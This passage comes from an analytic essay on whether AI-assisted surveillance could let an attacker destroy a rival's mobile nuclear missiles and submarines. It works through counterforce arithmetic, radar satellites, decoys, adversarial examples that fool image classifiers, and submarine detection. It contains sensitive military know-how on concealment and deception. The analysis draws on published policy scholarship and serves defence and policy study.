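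None of these calculations isolates the effect of AI. AI enters the CSIS estimate of 22 launchers only through the assumption that American surveillance will improve, with no matching assumption that China will get better at hiding.

### How many survivors are enough

Whether 30 surviving warheads count as success for the attacker depends on what it wants. In the early 1960s the American defence secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry in retaliation. Analysts estimated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter explain that this figure mostly marked the point where extra warheads added little damage, and was never an estimate of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. It also left out fire, and later calculations that included fire found that 40 one-megaton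 warheads could kill a fifth of the American population.

Damage limitation, the opposite aim, means destroying enough of an enemy's weapons to make a nuclear war meaningfully less terrible for oneself. Glaser and Fetter give a range for how far the enemy's surviving force must fall to achieve this. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities, which could wreck metropolitan areas producing more than a third of American output. The upper end is 40 equivalent megatons, a unit that reflects how the area a warhead destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power. The surviving Chinese mobile force in the CSIS estimate, at 425 kilotons per warhead, comes to about 17 equivalent megatons. With that force, China would have lost its ability to inflict assured destruction by McNamara's standard, but it could still do three times the damage at the lower end of Glaser and Fetter's range.

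In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes two camps. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. The other camp, whose approach has long been American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

Both can be right because they answer different questions. For a leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war, two cities are far too many to lose. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that even one bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder, and ten on ten cities "a disaster beyond history". Glaser and Fetter apply the same reasoning to a Cold War memorandum, which claimed that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could cut American deaths from 120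 million to between 10 and 40 million. It is hard to think of anything a president would do at the risk of 10 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million.

In a severe crisis the leader may believe that the enemy is about to attack anyway. The choice is then between possibly suffering a full first strike and certainly suffering whatever retaliation survives. Let q be the chance that the enemy attacks if the leader waits, F the number of cities lost in that attack, and S the number lost to retaliation if the leader strikes first. Striking first loses fewer of the leader's own cities on average only if

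q > S ÷ F.

If a full attack would destroy 20 cities and retaliation would destroy 2, the threshold for q is 10 per cent. On an ordinary day q might be one in a thousand, and waiting is far better. In a crisis q could seem much higher, which explains how a capability that is useless in peacetime could become tempting. The formula leaves out the people killed in the other country, the chance that the crisis ends peacefully and the fear of a worse result than the average. With an average of two surviving weapons and independent outcomes, there is still a one-in-twenty chance that five or more survive.

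It also makes the all-or-nothing arithmetic less reassuring for defenders. If better AI reduces the expected loss from ten cities to two, the attacker still has only about a 14 per cent chance of escaping retaliation altogether, but the threshold for striking first falls from 50 per cent to 10. An attacker can fall well short of total success and still make a crisis more dangerous, especially if the defender knows about the improvement and feels pressure to fire before losing its weapons.

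Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce. They argue that using nuclear weapons need not automatically mean suicide and mass slaughter (Lieber and Press 2016). Partial protection might also make an American threat to fight for an ally more believable. Glaser and Fetter think this benefit is small, because the conventional forces of the United States and its Asian allies should deter a large Chinese attack. They would give up damage limitation against China, since pursuing it would feed an arms race and pressure both sides to act early in a crisis. The threshold formula supports their concern about crises, but it can't measure how much allies' confidence is worth.

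The defender also has to decide how much is enough, a Cold War question that Wu replaces with "how uncertain is enough?" For decades China accepted that it might be unable to retaliate, and relied on its enemies being unable to rule out retaliation. In Wu's reading of the history, other governments began to treat China as able to retaliate once it had missiles that could reach them and some ability to move and hide those missiles, long before retaliation was assured.

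If Wu is right, a defender can fall far behind and still deter an attack. But the evidence is indirect, because a state that does not attack may have reasons other than fear of retaliation. As Winter-Levy notes, the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, which then had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A low standard is also most likely to be enough when nobody expects a war. In a crisis, the defender needs enough surviving weapons that striking first looks worse than waiting, even to an opposing leader who expects to be attacked.

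## Hiding mobile missiles from satellites and AI analysis

Premise 3 is that AI can improve at least one countermeasure for each kind of nuclear force. For mobile launchers, that countermeasure is hiding, but AI is also good at spotting trucks in images.

The attacker has to detect, identify and track every launcher, then hit them all almost simultaneously. An unsigned research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) points out that some launchers will be out of sight whenever leaders decide to attack. The attacker must therefore follow the launchers for days or weeks beforehand, day and night, in all weather.

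AI helps most to identify and track launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the American military has used algorithms since 2017 to pick out targets in drone footage, and has funded research on spotting North Korean launch preparations in satellite images. AI can also guess where to look next from a unit's habits. But it can't identify a launcher that no sensor has detected, so its usefulness depends first on sensor coverage.

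### What satellites see and when launchers move

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that optical satellites could have seen all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year. An attacker that wants to watch a whole force therefore needs radar, which works at night and through cloud.

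Satellites can use radar in two ways. Imaging radar builds a detailed picture of the ground, including parked vehicles, but the sharper the picture, the smaller the area it covers. Moving-target radar detects the slight change in the echo's frequency caused by a vehicle's motion, so it can't detect a truck that has stopped. Measuring this change from orbit is hard because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger one, but a Canadian satellite has detected cars travelling at only 8 kilometres an hour.

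Other satellites detect radio signals and work out where they come from. Launcher crews can limit what these satellites detect by using landlines or lasers to communicate, or by sending very short radio bursts.

Crews can also choose when to move. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can stay under cover during a pass and drive once the satellite has gone. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the attacker's hopeful assumption that satellite passes every 24 minutes, combined with drones and other aircraft, would be enough to track launchers in real time. A truck averaging 60 kilometres an hour can travel 24 kilometres between passes. An attacker that knew only the truck's starting point would have to search a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres. If the truck hides during each pass and drives during two more gaps, the circle grows to about 16,000 square kilometres.

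Roads and terrain rule out most of that circle, and the attacker's AI can rank the remaining hiding places. The Stanton Foundation proposal describes the attacker's knowledge as a map of probabilities. A sighting shrinks the uncertain area, and a search that finds nothing rules out some roads, but every unobserved move spreads the probability out again. The defender needs little more than a timetable of satellite passes to move launchers unobserved. The defender's AI could add cloud forecasts and drone sightings to that timetable, and vary the routes of a hundred launchers so that the attacker's software finds no pattern in them.

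### How many radar satellites tracking would take

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, models this contest from detection to attack. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and estimated how reliably each would detect launchers, using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random variations. Another model tracked how uncertain the attacker was about the launchers' locations. He planned the attack by laying weapons side by side across the areas where launchers might be. He did this for a rival of equal strength and for a weaker one, both based on real nuclear forces, and calculated how many satellites the attacker would need.

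The answer was 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. An earlier American proposal, which the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007, had 21 radar satellites and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for twenty years. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched a given area for fairly fast-moving vehicles only 40 to 67 per cent of the time.

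MacDonald also found that the defender could beat the satellites with several countermeasures that were cheap or already available. The Stanton Foundation proposal makes a similar argument and names jammers and simple physical decoys. According to the proposal, these could be decisive because no other sensor can watch large areas at night or through cloud, so a defender that defeats the radar could again avoid surveillance in those conditions. The history of submarines is less encouraging for defenders, because the Soviet Union knew how to make its boats quieter long before it managed to do so.

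In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a Stanford talk about a follow-up paper, MacDonald (2023) argued that most scholars assume crews will operate their launchers badly. He said that simple changes in how crews operate would keep the launchers survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future.

Li (2007) is more cautious in an older study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, which examined whether a proposed American radar system could track one type of Chinese missile. He too doubted that the system could keep track of the launchers if China took fairly simple countermeasures, but he concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with weapons to spare can strike a wide area without knowing the launcher's exact location.

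### Whether cheaper satellites change the result

Launch prices have fallen sharply, but launch is a small part of a satellite's total cost. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and it could fall to $500 on Starship. At the Falcon Heavy price, launching even a ten-tonne satellite would cost $15 million, while MacDonald's total works out at several billion dollars per satellite.

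Radar satellites have also become cheaper, but each one covers less. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, and their best images show details a quarter of a metre across. Each covers about a hundredth as much area per orbit as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study would have. A hundred of them would cover as much area as one large satellite and cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, roughly what the Congressional Budget Office expected each additional large satellite to cost, without adjusting for inflation. The price of covering a square kilometre has therefore fallen much less than the price of a satellite. But a hundred small satellites can be spread around the Earth, which leaves shorter gaps in coverage than one large satellite does. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could provide persistent coverage.

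The United States has begun to build satellites for tracking moving targets. Albon (2025), in *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*, reported plans to launch the first satellites for tracking ground targets within a year. According to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*, the Space Force has set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space. Wolfe (2026), in *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*, reported that in July 2026 the nominee to lead the service called such satellites a top priority for deterrence.

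A cost of a few hundred billion dollars is therefore less of a barrier than it was in 2021, especially for a government that also wants the satellites for conventional war. MacDonald's argument about countermeasures is stronger, since jammers and decoys still work when satellites get cheaper. But if a constellation had no gaps in coverage, missile crews would lose their safest time to move and would have to travel through tunnels, among decoys or under jamming. They could also stay parked under cover, but an attacker that had watched them arrive would know where they were.

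### A hundred launchers and nine hundred decoys

Decoys make it harder for an attacker to identify the real launchers. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's sensors see all 1,000 objects. The attacker uses a classifier, which is image-sorting software, to pick out the real ones. The classifier's detection rate is the share of real launchers it labels as real, and its false-alarm rate is the share of decoys it labels as real.

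| Case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Launchers on the target list | Decoys on the list | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 10% | 95 | 90 | 185 |
| Better decoys | 95% | 50% | 95 | 450 | 545 |
| Better classifier | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9 | 108 |

Better decoys triple the number of targets to 545 but don't hide any more launchers. An attacker that could strike all 545 targets would still destroy 95 launchers, assuming every weapon worked. The decoys protect the launchers by using up weapons. If the attacker had only 185 weapons and chose among the 545 targets at random, it would destroy about 32 launchers and leave 68.

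This could matter a great deal for China. If the United States attacked all of China's silos, it could have only about ten warheads left for everything else, and even the shortest list in the table has 108 targets.

Adding more decoys of the same quality achieves little against a good classifier. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the defender would need 44,600 decoys rather than 900 to bring the attacker's target list back up to 545. Making each decoy more convincing would work better, and AI could help by testing designs against the defender's own classifiers.

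Here too the attacker's next step is to change its software, while the defender may have to rebuild 900 objects. The defender can avoid some of the delay from rebuilding by using decoys whose heat or radio signals it can change through software.

A defender can also disguise the real launcher as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images would not have been enough to distinguish it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Those lorries would have served as free decoys. If a classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate checked 300,000 lorries, it would wrongly flag 3,000 of them as launchers.

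Fetter and Sankaran also warn that an error rate of just 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That would require about a million other vehicles for each launcher, which is plausible when searching a large country but not when searching around a few known bases. A disguised launcher also loses much of its protection if it travels in a recognisable convoy.

### Fooling the classifier

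A defender may be able to cause errors in AI analysis on purpose. Researchers have found that a tiny, calculated change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples, and researchers have also made physical versions, such as altered stop signs meant to fool self-driving cars.

Fetter and Sankaran's survey describes two further findings that make this more useful to a defender. An image that fools one classifier often fools others, even those built by different people using different methods. Researchers have also fooled a classifier without knowing its inner workings or training data. They trained a substitute to do the same job, found images that fooled it, and used those images on the original.

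The survey infers that a capable state might defeat an attacker's software without fully understanding it. That is possible, but the researchers could see how the original classifier labelled their images. A defender would not see the output of an attacker's secret military system, so it would have to hope that whatever fools its own classifiers also fools the attacker's. A paint pattern that works on photographs may also have no effect on radar images.

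The attacker can try to make its software more robust, but this has proved difficult. In 2020 one team defeated 13 recently proposed methods of protecting classifiers. But nobody had found a trick that worked against every classifier, so Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side can be sure of success. Most of the studies they cite appeared before 2022, and image models have improved greatly since. Their weaknesses may have changed, and the published record can't show whether they are now easier or harder to exploit.

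Classifiers can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise missiles with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When testers switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its estimated success rate was 90 per cent. If an error like this persuaded an attacker's leaders that a strike would work, the defender could be attacked even though its launchers would survive.

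### Geist's argument for automated deception

RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to increase uncertainty in war, makes the fullest case for the defender. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) proposes "fog of war machines", automated planners that work out which decoys, false signals and real movements would most confuse an enemy. Geist developed the idea in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). The argument has five premises.

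1. The finder has to work out where the launchers are from sensor data that is mostly irrelevant, noisy or false.
2. The hider can observe its own forces as much as it likes, so it can model them accurately.
3. The finder has few confirmed examples to learn from, and the hider can limit or falsify them.
4. AI can use the hider's model to produce convincing deceptions.
5. More sensors and more computing power don't remove the finder's disadvantage.

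Therefore AI may help the hider as much as the finder, or more.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is right about the hider's own vehicles, but a deception has to work on the finder's sensors, which the hider knows less well. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) argues that a defender can test countermeasures in its own simulations of an attack, while the attacker must plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. This helps the defender only if the simulated sensors resemble the real ones.

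Premise 3 depends on what the hider does in peacetime. Crews have to train with real launchers, and every exercise or parade gives the finder more pictures to learn from. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that the hider could add false features to its genuine radio traffic. Software that had learned to expect those features might then miss a real launcher once the hider stopped adding them. The hider would need the discipline to do this for years, and would have to keep informers from revealing it.

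Premise 4 has the least direct evidence. Geist and Blumenthal rely on a method in which one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and each learns from the other's results. The method has produced convincing photographs of people who don't exist, and they argue that it could also fake the sensor signatures of military targets. This is a reasonable inference, but fooling a network of military sensors is harder than fooling someone looking at a photograph.

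They also argue that deception, though useful, doesn't already dominate warfare because commanders have planned it haphazardly and been reluctant to give it resources. Even so, Britain persuaded Germany in the Second World War to expect the Allied landing near Calais rather than in Normandy. AI could make such planning more systematic and less laborious, but the enemy might still see through the deception, which can leave the deceiver worse off than if it had done nothing.

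Geist gives two reasons for premise 5, and Lin's review explains both. First, more data doesn't help unless the finder knows which data to trust, and it can't learn this from the same doubtful data. Second, combining the data can require an impossible amount of computing. If two satellite passes each record ten identical trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one image with those in the other. A computer can find the best match between two passes without trying every combination, but with three or more passes, no known method is fast in every case.

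Lin points out that this limit applies to the worst case, and that real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also look for approximate answers, which often take far less computation. Both are good replies for an ordinary battle, where finding most of the targets is useful, but they are less helpful for a disarming strike, which has to find nearly all of them while the hider tries to create the worst case.

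Deception has limits even if all five premises hold. Geist and Blumenthal note that it can misdirect a strike but can't protect anything a strike hits. They also expect it to make governments more nervous, because neither side could be sure what the other was hiding.

### Many sensors and human sources

Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, argues that more data can help find mobile launchers, though he agrees that no single technology, such as satellites or drones, will make them easy to find. He expects the breakthrough to come from "high touch" reconnaissance, in which many kinds of sensor repeatedly observe the same target without its crew noticing. Sources would include drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders. AI would direct the sensors, combine the results and pass the targets to weapons.

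A decoy that has to fool all of these is much harder to build, because it needs the right shape, radar echo, heat and radio traffic, and perhaps soldiers carrying phones. Suppose that the attacker in the earlier case of better decoys now has three kinds of sensor, each with a 95 per cent detection rate and a 50 per cent false-alarm rate, and that their errors are independent. If the attacker strikes only what all three identify as a launcher, the number of decoys on its target list falls from 450 to about 112, but it misses 14 launchers instead of 5, because a launcher is left off the list if any one sensor fails to detect it. If the attacker accepts agreement between any two sensors, it misses fewer than one launcher on average, but the number of decoys on the list rises back to 450.

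Bracken's objection is strong because more or better sensors could let the attacker improve on both counts at once. But it depends on the sensors' errors being independent. A tunnel or a thick roof hides a launcher from several kinds of sensor at the same time, and so does bad weather if the attacker relies on cameras and drones. The defender can also disguise the real launcher to fail just one of the attacker's tests, which may be easier than building a decoy that passes them all.

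Human sources are a more serious problem for Geist's argument. An insider who reveals which vehicles carry missiles makes the decoys useless, however well they imitate a launcher. Bracken warns that agents, saboteurs or a computer staffer with a flash drive could betray a force or disrupt its command. AI adds to the danger by making it quicker to search stolen records for routes and hiding places.

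The best protection against spies stealing missile crews' movement plans is to keep fewer plans on file. If a crew picks its next hiding place at random after leaving base, headquarters has no plan for a spy to copy. But commanders then also know less about where the crew is, which makes it harder to reach with orders.

### Iranian launchers and Russian bombers

An attacker can smuggle drones into a country and then use them against its weapons, as Israel did against Iranian missile launchers and Ukraine did against Russian bombers in 2025. CSIS reports that Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the next waves. The drop suggests that Israel's campaign worked, whatever the exact number of launchers destroyed, although Iran may also have been saving missiles. Israel's claim to have destroyed 120 launchers should be treated with some caution,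 because aircrews' claims from the 1991 Scud hunt held up badly.

CSIS considers the Israeli campaign a closer guide to a nuclear attack than the 1991 hunt. It cites Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who argued in 2014 that the Iraqi case involved lower stakes and different intelligence. A state planning to disarm a nuclear rival would prepare for years, as Israel did, and would use agents as well as satellites.

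In other ways the Iranian case was much easier for the attacker. Israel could strike, look again and strike the next day, and each launcher that fired helped reveal its position. A nuclear attacker would have to find the launchers before they fired. CSIS adds that aircraft or drones can loiter over a search area only if the attacker controls the air, which the United States could not count on over China.

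Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields came closer to a nuclear case because it targeted bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Small drones launched from cargo trucks hit about 40 aircraft. But the bombers were standing in the open at known bases, so the attack is weak evidence of whether anyone can find a hidden launcher. It also could not have disarmed Russia, which has nuclear missiles on land and at sea as well.

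CSIS regards the fixed garrisons where China keeps its mobile missile launchers in peacetime as highly vulnerable. Decoys and timetables of satellite passes can't protect a launcher that is still in its garrison when the attack begins. Protecting launchers there depends mostly on guards, shelters and moving them out before an attack.

Bracken wrote in 2020 that no country had ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to protect them from. A state could avoid this risk by always keeping some launchers away from their garrisons, as navies keep some missile submarines at sea, but it would have to pay for extra crews and accept nuclear missiles on its roads in peacetime.

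## Hiding submarines

Missile submarines at sea already hide better than missile trucks on land, so premise 3, that AI can improve a countermeasure for each kind of force, should be easiest to defend for submarines. Missing a submarine is also worse for the attacker than missing a truck. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one has probably failed.

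### Detecting a submarine and following it

Sound is the only signal that travels far underwater. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the hunter, but it mainly gives the direction of the noise and little about its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, so it has time to move away.

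The range of passive sonar depends heavily on how fast the target moves. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The study estimated that a large seabed listening array could detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres, but a slow one at only 5 to 63. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres.

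Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, considers a search at such ranges. Suppose ten American attack submarines, the nuclear-powered boats that hunt ships and other submarines, look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of Chinese or Russian waters. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour, hears everything within 10 kilometres, and knows which fifth of the area its target patrols. It has no false alarms to check and no opposition to avoid.

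If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five in 63 days. But a moving boat can slip into water that a hunter has already searched, so the chance of finding it after t days is roughly

1 − e^(−t/63).

The hunters need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding each boat, and even then the chance that they have found all five is only 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance that they have found all five is about 10 per cent. Better sonar would shorten the search, and doubling the sonar's range would halve the search time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding each boat within ten days, the hunters would have to hear it from almost 190 kilometres away, about twice the longest range in the Miyako study.

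An attacker can avoid this search by waiting outside a port and following each boat as it leaves. But a hunter that only listens has to keep changing course to work out the target's distance, and over a long patrol it must be able to move faster than the target without making enough noise to give itself away. American submarines could do this against noisy Soviet ones, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

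### Whether protection improves faster

Stefanick forecasts that missile submarines will stay reliable for at least 20 years because he thinks protection for them will very likely improve faster than the threats to them. He bases this on the limits of signal processing and on the advantage of operating near home.

A search algorithm checks thousands or millions of patches of ocean an hour, nearly all of them empty. Suppose a satellite network checks 10 million square kilometres every hour, one square kilometre at a time, and mistakes one empty square in a million for a submarine. It will report ten false submarines an hour, or 240 a day. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the network less sensitive, but then it also misses faint signals from real submarines.

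Tracking software has to group these contacts by which ones came from the same object, and it can link false ones into a plausible path. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracker can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense. Better AI could handle more false alarms by classifying each contact more accurately, but it can't recover information the sensor never recorded.

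The advantage of operating near home applies mainly to China and Russia. Both keep their missile submarines in protected home waters, called bastions, within reach of their own aircraft, ships and shore radar. They can use active sonar there freely because they don't need to hide. They can also connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable, recharge drones nearby and lay remotely controlled mines. A hostile submarine has to stay quiet and carry all its equipment and supplies with it. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

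A hunter in these waters is searching for a boat while the defender's sensors search for the hunter. If a is the rate at which the sensors find hunters and b is the rate at which a hunter finds its target, then

chance that the defender finds the hunter first = a ÷ (a + b).

If each search would take 60 days on average, the hunter has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding first. Tripling the number of sensors raises that chance to 75 per cent. If AI instead doubles both search rates, the chance stays at 50 per cent and the contest ends sooner. Those odds are poor for an attacker that has to find several boats. With one hunter assigned to each of five boats, and independent outcomes, all five hunters would succeed first only about 3 per cent of the time.

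This covers only the first detection, and the defender still has to drive the hunter away. But if the hunter finds the boat first, the defender gets another chance to detect the hunter, because the boat can lead it past friendly sensors. The CIA called such a search for followers "delousing".

AI detection software may also be easier to train for a navy's home waters. A navy knows where its own ships and submarines are, and its fixed sensors record the same water all year, so it can label the recordings and use them for training. An attacker has far fewer labelled recordings from those waters. Stefanick infers that AI would probably improve detection more for the defender. His paper appeared in early 2025, before today's AI models, but this point and his points about noise and distance don't depend on which model a navy uses.

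Much of Stefanick's evidence shows that protecting a submarine is easier than threatening one, not that protection improves faster. The claim that it improves faster rests mainly on building time, since a navy can install a new sensor near its own coast sooner than it can build a network across a distant ocean. That is a good reason, but he doesn't measure either rate. He also assumes that both sides' sensors improve in parallel, which is close to premise 5. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right in that case, but objects that AI could put one side many years ahead.

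Stefanick and Pimpale also consider different attacks. Stefanick concentrates on a long crisis or conventional war, in which the defender has sent its boats to sea and can attack the forces hunting them. Pimpale is most concerned about a surprise attack in peacetime, when only a handful of boats are at sea and the defender can't sink a foreign submarine merely for being nearby. If the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of keeping track of each boat, it has a 64 per cent chance of tracking two boats at once, but only a 33 per cent chance of tracking all five if there are five at sea. The defender can therefore make tracking harder by keeping more boats at sea in peacetime, which requires crews and maintenance but no new technology.

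### Satellites and underwater drones

Pimpale proposes combining radar satellites, laser satellites, better sonar and many underwater drones. He accepts that none of them would be decisive alone, but thinks a state with a sufficient AI lead could deploy a useful network in 2 to 4 years. He considers the satellites the most important part because they could search the whole ocean without knowing roughly where a submarine was. They might also make it unnecessary to follow submarines. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels only 5 kilometres in the half-hour a missile might take to arrive, so one good sighting of every submarine just before the attack could be enough.

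The radar satellites would look for a submarine's wake, the disturbance that a moving boat can cause at the surface. Stefanick cites Chinese simulations in which radar could sometimes detect this wake. The chance of detection fell sharply if the boat was slow or deep, if the wind was strong, or if the radar was very distant relative to its own speed, which is a disadvantage for satellites. He knows of no evidence that an orbiting radar could reliably detect a slow, deep missile submarine without producing many false alarms.

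Shallow water makes wakes easier to see, so Pimpale expects radar to threaten Chinese and Russian submarines more than American ones. But the defender can fly its own radar aircraft over these waters. A hostile attack submarine may have to move quickly there to keep track of its target, which could make its wake easier to see than the target's.

The laser satellites would use lidar, which sends pulses of light into the sea and measures how long they take to return. According to Pimpale, lidar can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and China is developing a system that reaches 500 metres. Those depths look optimistic for a satellite. If very clear seawater halves the light every 20 metres, a pulse that travels down 200 metres and back returns about a millionth as strong. At 500 metres, the echo would be another billion times weaker.

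Lidar also needs a lot of power to cover a useful area. Drawing on a published model, Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire roughly 2,000 pulses a second, each of about one joule, to hit a submarine three times while passing overhead. That comes to 2 kilowatts of laser light, which is feasible, but it covers only a single line of sea. To cover a strip 100 kilometres wide with lines 100 metres apart, the satellite would need about 2 megawatts, and it would still miss some submarines between the lines. Any other object about 10 metres across would produce a false contact.

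Cloud blocks the laser too. Average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50 to nearly 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose a clear day. If cloud hides each of five widely separated boats half the time, all five will be under clear sky about one day in 32. If it hides each boat 80 per cent of the time, that happens about one day in 3,000. An attacker might be willing to wait a month, but probably not eight years. The boats would also still have to be shallow enough for the laser to detect.

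The drones have limited endurance. A Chinese study estimated that one large American drone with a new hydrogen-and-oxygen power system could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres at about half that speed. It would run out of energy after 29 hours at the higher speed or 12 days at the lower one, whereas a missile submarine can stay submerged for months.

Several drones could take turns following the submarine, but nobody could predict where each handover would happen. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres and spaces them that far apart across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. That requires about 100,000 drones on station, plus others in transit or under repair. Doubling the signalling range would cut the number to 25,000, but a louder signal is easier for the submarine to hear.

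AI could make the drones cheaper and give them better judgement. Pimpale suggests extending their endurance with small nuclear power sources. Stefanick argues that a drone with a reactor would need as much quieting as a modern submarine and would therefore cost nearly as much as a crewed attack submarine.

Magnetic sensors also need to be close to the target. Conventional sensors can detect a submarine at about 1 kilometre, and some researchers claim that new quantum sensors can do so at 6 kilometres. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so six times the range requires 216 times the sensitivity. Extending the range from 6 to 60 kilometres would require sensitivity to improve by another factor of 1,000.

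Pimpale's best argument is that AI could combine many weak signals, since much of the remaining work is in software. But as with launchers on land, one countermeasure can weaken several signals at once. A submarine that slows down makes less noise and leaves a smaller wake, and going deep makes it harder to find with both radar and lidar.

### Quick countermeasures and quieter hulls

Pimpale expects a new class of submarine to take at least 5 to 7 years, even with AI doing most of the design work, while the attacker's detection network would take 2 to 4. He concludes that the defender could face a window of vulnerability. But that window closes when the first adequate countermeasure enters service, and a new class of submarine would probably be one of the last to do so.

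Crews can change their patrol routes, slow down or go deeper almost immediately. They can also play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. In shallow water, distant sounds lose the high frequencies that help a listener tell a recording from a real submarine. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a more elaborate decoy, an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. It is unclear whether the drone is in service.

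Decoys slow a search by giving the hunter false contacts to check. If a hunter meets four false contacts per day of searching and spends six hours checking each one, the whole search takes twice as long. If AI cuts each check to one hour, the delay is only a sixth as long. To restore the original delay, the defender has to build six times as many decoys or improve the sounds they play until each check takes six hours again.

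Defenders can also interfere with satellites. Lidar light returning from deep water is so weak that a modest light source on the surface could mask it or create a false contact. Radar is harder to deceive because a convincing false echo requires very accurate information about the satellite's position, but simple noise may be enough to hide a faint wake.

These measures have limits. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, so a Chinese submarine there can't go below even the 200 metres that Pimpale gives for lidar, though other Chinese patrol areas are thousands of metres deep. An attacker also knows roughly where to look for submarines that stay in home waters, and the ships and aircraft that guard those waters can't be used elsewhere.

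Making a submarine quieter helps wherever it goes, but takes longer than other ways of hiding it. It requires machinery that doesn't pass vibrations to the hull, precisely made propellers, and technicians who can maintain both. Further quieting also helps less as the submarine's noise approaches the background noise of the sea. Stefanick expects design changes over the next 20 years to reduce detection range only slightly, and thinks maintenance will matter more.

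### The Soviet response to American trailing

The Cold War shows how long these countermeasures can take against a capable hunter. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, describes the American side. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so most of the boats that carried them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. The US Navy installed listening arrays on the seabed to detect them. Sound travels more slowly at a certain depth than in the water above or below, so it keeps bending back towards that depth and fades less with distance. This let the arrays pick up noisy submarines hundreds of miles away.

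They gave only a rough location, but aircraft and attack submarines could then find the boat, and an attack submarine sometimes followed it for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet boats they were following.

The Soviet Union learned of the general danger early. Stefanick cites a CIA assessment from September 1972 that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to follow its missile submarines. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. The Soviet Union also had a spy ring inside the US Navy, led by John Walker. The ring was exposed in 1985, and The War Horse, a military news outlet, reports that it had gone undetected for nearly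 18 years, so it was probably active by the late 1960s.

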